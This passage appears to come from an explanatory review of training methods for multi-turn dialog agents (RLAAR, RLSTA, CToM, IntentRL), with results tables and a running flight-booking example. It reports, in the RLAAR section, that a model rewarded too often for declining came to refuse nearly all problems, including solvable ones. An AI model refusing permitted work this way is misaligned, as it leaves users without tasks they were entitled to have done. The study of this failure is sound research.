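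An alternative, training the same model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, left the ratio at 62.7%. This is weak evidence against imitation because Gemini was a poor teacher, with a ratio of only 56.6% itself.

The share of unanswerable conversations has to be small. Li and colleagues varied it for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Share of training conversations with missing facts | Score in conversation, as % of score on the list | Declines when facts are missing |
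|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8 | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8% |

At 50%, the model declined almost every problem, including those it had enough information to solve. Declining is easier to learn than solving problems, so a model that is often rewarded for declining stops attempting to solve them. A dialog agent trained this way would avoid false assumptions but would also fail to complete tasks such as booking a flight.

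RLAAR addresses how false assumptions form, not how an agent recovers from them. It would help an agent that had no departure time, but the flight agent has already assumed one, so it has no reason to wait. Abstaining is also different from asking for the missing fact. The simulated user supplies the next fact whatever the model writes, but a real user might not know which fact to give.

### Letting go of an earlier answer

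Chen and colleagues attribute most failures to contextual inertia. They object that waiting doesn't help when the user has already stated the whole problem and then corrects part of it. Answering was reasonable the first time, but the model now has to abandon that answer. Their method, RLSTA, trains it to do so.

They begin with conversations in which the model goes wrong, and put all the user's facts into one message. They keep only the cases where the model does better with that message than in the conversation, which shows that it can solve the problem. They then train the model's last reply in the conversation with this reward:

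R = Rᵥ + αRₛ

Rᵥ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Rₛ measures how natural the reply would have been if the model had received all the facts at once. The original model reads a single message containing those facts and assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. Rₛ is the geometric mean of these probabilities. For example, a three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would score the cube root of 0.216, which is 0.6. In the experiments α was one eighth, so a correct answer always counted for more than a natural one.

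An example shows why this discourages inertia. A user asks what John's physical therapy cost and says he went twice a week for six weeks, for two hours each time. In an earlier reply, the model made up the claim that insurance covers 80% of the cost. When the user adds that each hour cost $125, the untrained model still applies the insurance and answers $600. The trained model multiplies 24 hours by $125 and answers $3,000. The user never mentioned insurance, so a model given only the user's messages would assign a low probability to a reply that does, and Rₛ would be lower.

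Chen and colleagues trained each model on 500 or 600 conversations about maths and compared the results with those of plain reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. The table shows the percentage of maths problems the models solved.

| Model | Facts added: untrained | Plain | RLSTA | Facts corrected: untrained | Plain | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
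| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

RLSTA improved every model in both kinds of conversation. It beat plain reinforcement learning by 4 to 8 points when the user added facts. The extra reward helped much less when the user corrected facts, which is closer to what the flight user has to do. In those conversations, RLSTA was ahead by 1 to 2 points for three models and behind by 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, differences that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement after corrections therefore came from rewarding right answers in conversations that had gone wrong. The extra reward may have helped less after corrections partly because the training data contained two to four times as many conversations with added facts as with corrected ones.

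Training on examples of good replies was much less dependable. It lowered Llama's score after corrections from 58.5% to 51.9%, and training on pairs of good and bad replies lowered it to 36.8%.

RLSTA seems to have taught the models something more general than how to solve these maths problems. All four also improved at programming, which was not in the training data. Chen and colleagues then combined the two kinds of conversation, so that the user got every fact wrong and corrected them all at the end. Qwen3-4B's score in these conversations rose from 57.4% to 85.8%. After training, the models' final answers still closely resembled the previous reply when it was useful, but less so when it was misleading.

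Training with Rₛ alone, which does not check the answer, worked about as well as training with the full reward. This could be useful for tasks such as travel planning, where no program can check the answer, but the trainer would still need a full and correct statement of what the user wanted.

RLSTA and RLAAR performed about equally well. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average ratio of conversation score to list score was 74.4% with RLSTA and 76.4% with RLAAR. RLSTA was better at maths and tool commands, while RLAAR was better at database queries and programming, which was part of its training. Telling the RLSTA model to abstain when facts were missing raised its average to 77.3%. Chen and colleagues took RLAAR's figures from its paper and didn't rerun it, so a gap of two or three points means little.

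RLSTA appears to beat CollabLLM more decisively, but the test didn't reward CollabLLM's main skill, which is asking the user for missing details. With Llama-3.1-8B and a simulated user who revealed facts gradually, RLSTA raised the maths score from 44.3% to 65.4%, while CollabLLM scored 43.3%. In programming, RLSTA raised the score from 22.3% to 30.9%, while CollabLLM scored 21.4%. The simulated user revealed every fact whether or not the agent asked. A fair comparison would also include users who withhold a detail until the agent asks for it, and RLSTA doesn't train agents for such users.

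RLSTA could help the flight agent only if the agent reads the request correctly when it comes in one message. If the agent misreads "Not before 6 p.m." even then, the model that supplies the standard for a good reply makes the same mistake, and the filter would probably discard the conversation. The corrections used in training also include the right fact, and Chen and colleagues didn't test a user who only says no.

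### Anticipating the user's objection

An agent could avoid some corrections from the user by predicting what they would object to and correcting its response before showing it. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this. Yang and colleagues' *ToM-agent* also predicted the user's replies, but it relied on written prompts and used each prediction only after the user had replied.

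At each turn the agent, CToM, asks a question, works on a draft or submits its last draft as final. When it drafts, it goes through these steps:

1. It writes a draft that the user can't see.
2. It predicts, in the user's voice, how the user would reply.
3. A fixed set of rules checks the predicted reply for signs of dissatisfaction, such as "wrong", "still" or a question mark.
4. If the rules find any, the agent revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times. Otherwise it shows the draft.

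For example, a user asks for a piece of writing that includes the character Ultron. An ordinary model immediately writes a long draft, and the user has to correct it twice. CToM asks about the tone, then writes a hidden draft and predicts that the user will find the Ultron section weak. It rewrites that section, and the user accepts the first version they see.

The agent learns to predict from a simulated user's replies. For the draft it showed, the target is the reply that the user gave. For hidden drafts, the researchers ask the simulated user afterwards how it would have replied. The prediction loss for one draft is:

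L = −(1/|u|) log π(u | h, d)

Here u is the user's reply, |u| is its length in tokens, d is the draft, and h is the conversation so far, including any earlier hidden drafts and predictions from the same turn. π is the probability the model gave that reply. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the reply, averaged over its tokens, and the full loss averages this over all drafts. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave every token 0.9. Training lowers this loss, rewards success at the task, and slightly penalizes the number and length of messages.

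Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with a larger Qwen model playing the user. To find out what the prediction loss contributed, they also trained a version without it. That version had the same instructions and still predicted replies and revised its drafts, but it was not trained to predict accurately. The table gives scores out of 100 with standard errors.

| Version | Maths | Coding | Writing |
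|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, simple prompt | 69.14 ± 1.97 | 34.00 ± 3.19 | 13.69 ± 0.36 |
| Plain reinforcement learning, simple prompt | 74.08 ± 1.67 | 48.91 ± 3.24 | 17.92 ± 0.29 |
| CToM without prediction training | 77.81 ± 1.77 | 46.98 ± 3.13 | 18.03 ± 0.44 |
| CToM | 79.62 ± 1.65 | 51.05 ± 3.08 | 19.08 ± 0.51 |

The last two rows come closest to a controlled comparison between self-revision alone and self-revision guided by a learned model of the user. Prediction training added 1.8 points in maths, 4.1 in coding and 1.1 in writing. If the two rows were independent, the standard errors of these gains would be about 2.4, 4.4 and 0.7, so none would reach two standard errors. Both versions were tested on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might give a clearer result.

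Zeng and colleagues also compared a second pair of versions, both trained without the penalty for effort. Prediction training raised the score by 5.0 points in maths, 6.3 in coding and 1.1 in writing, and the gains in maths and writing are just over two standard errors. All six differences across the two pairs favour prediction training, so a real benefit is likely. But each version was trained only once, and the standard errors don't show how much the scores would change if it were trained again.

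Other measurements fit the explanation that better predictions lead to better drafts. On coding tasks, the word overlap between predicted and actual replies rose from 14% to 44% with prediction training, and didn't rise without it. The user also had to send 8% fewer replies on coding tasks and 17% fewer on writing tasks.

In conversations where the agent's first program failed at least one test, CToM eventually scored 46.2 with the user's feedback, compared with 40.5 for the version without prediction training. The two models with the simple prompt never recovered because they submitted their first program as final, so their low scores reflect when they stopped more than whether they could revise. The result also concerns errors in programs, though some of these probably came from wrong guesses about what the user wanted.

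Gong and colleagues found no significant benefit from theory-of-mind techniques on tasks with definite goals. However, they adapted general techniques, while Zeng and colleagues trained on the tasks themselves.

CToM's behaviour shows that asking questions is only one way to check an assumption. After training, it asked no questions in maths. Questions made up 3% of its actions in coding and 33% in writing, where the request leaves most of the document open. A draft program shows the user what the agent has assumed, much as an offer of a 3 p.m. flight does, and the user can then object.

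Zeng and colleagues tested whether the agent should have asked more by adding a reward for varying its actions. The share of questions rose to 22% in maths, 21% in coding and 46% in writing, and scores fell by 7.1, 2.1 and 0.3 points. A version without prediction training also asked more and scored lower in all three areas. The drop in maths is large, but those problems were complete from the start, so there was little to ask about. In writing, the drops are well within the margin of error. The experiment shows that forcing an agent to ask more can lower its scores, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen extra question would, because the reward encouraged variety rather than good questions.

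No human users took part. The simulated user was easier to predict than real users because it followed fixed instructions, such as replying "ok" when a program seemed right, so the model may have learned the habits of one simulator. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

Even a good predictor of user responses might not notice the flight agent's mistake. If the agent has assumed that the user wants to leave before six, it will predict that they will accept a 3 p.m. flight. To notice the mistake, it needs a sign that something is wrong, and a refusal would provide one if training had taught it what refusals usually mean.

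### Did anyone test repeated questions?

The most direct evidence comes from participants' comments in Wu and colleagues' study. One wrote that the untrained model instructed to ask questions "asked me the same questions over and over". Another complained that CollabLLM had asked them to repeat information they had already given. Training an agent to ask more questions can therefore produce the repetition that makes a loop annoying. The researchers quote these comments as typical complaints, but don't count how often the agents repeated questions.

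Several other studies deal with repeated questions but don't measure them separately. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user gives an unhelpful reply to a repeated question, which lowers the number of details the agent collects per turn, but irrelevant questions lower it too. CToM is instructed never to ask again about something the user has answered, and Zeng and colleagues count the user's replies but not the repeated questions. RLAAR and RLSTA don't train models to ask questions at all.

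In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest because they directly train an agent not to repeat itself. The agent interviews a user before a second agent spends perhaps half an hour researching and writing a report. They first trained it on 371 sequences of questions and ideal answers generated from 50 sample tasks. After this training, the agent was prone to "repeated behaviors, irrelevant questions, and stubborn reactions to user feedback". The sequences contained only good questions, so the agent had never had to deal with the consequences of a bad one.

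In a second stage, the agent talked to a simulated user that marked a question as redundant if it was too similar to the earlier conversation, and the agent lost points. An acceptable question earned one point for being a single question, plus twice its similarity to something worth asking (at most 1). A question with a similarity of 0.8 would earn 2.6 points. A repeated question with a penalty of 1 would lose 2 points but still earn the point for being a single question, for a total of −1.

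Luo and colleagues report that the full method uncovered more of what users wanted and led to better reports. These results show that the interviews improved overall, but not how much of the improvement came from less repetition.

The penalty would also work badly on the flight agent's questions. Its questions about airline, seat and price differ enough to pass a similarity check, even though none can lead to the right flight. "Did you mean that you want to leave after six?" is the only question that could end the loop, but it might lose points because it closely resembles the agent's earlier question about departure times.
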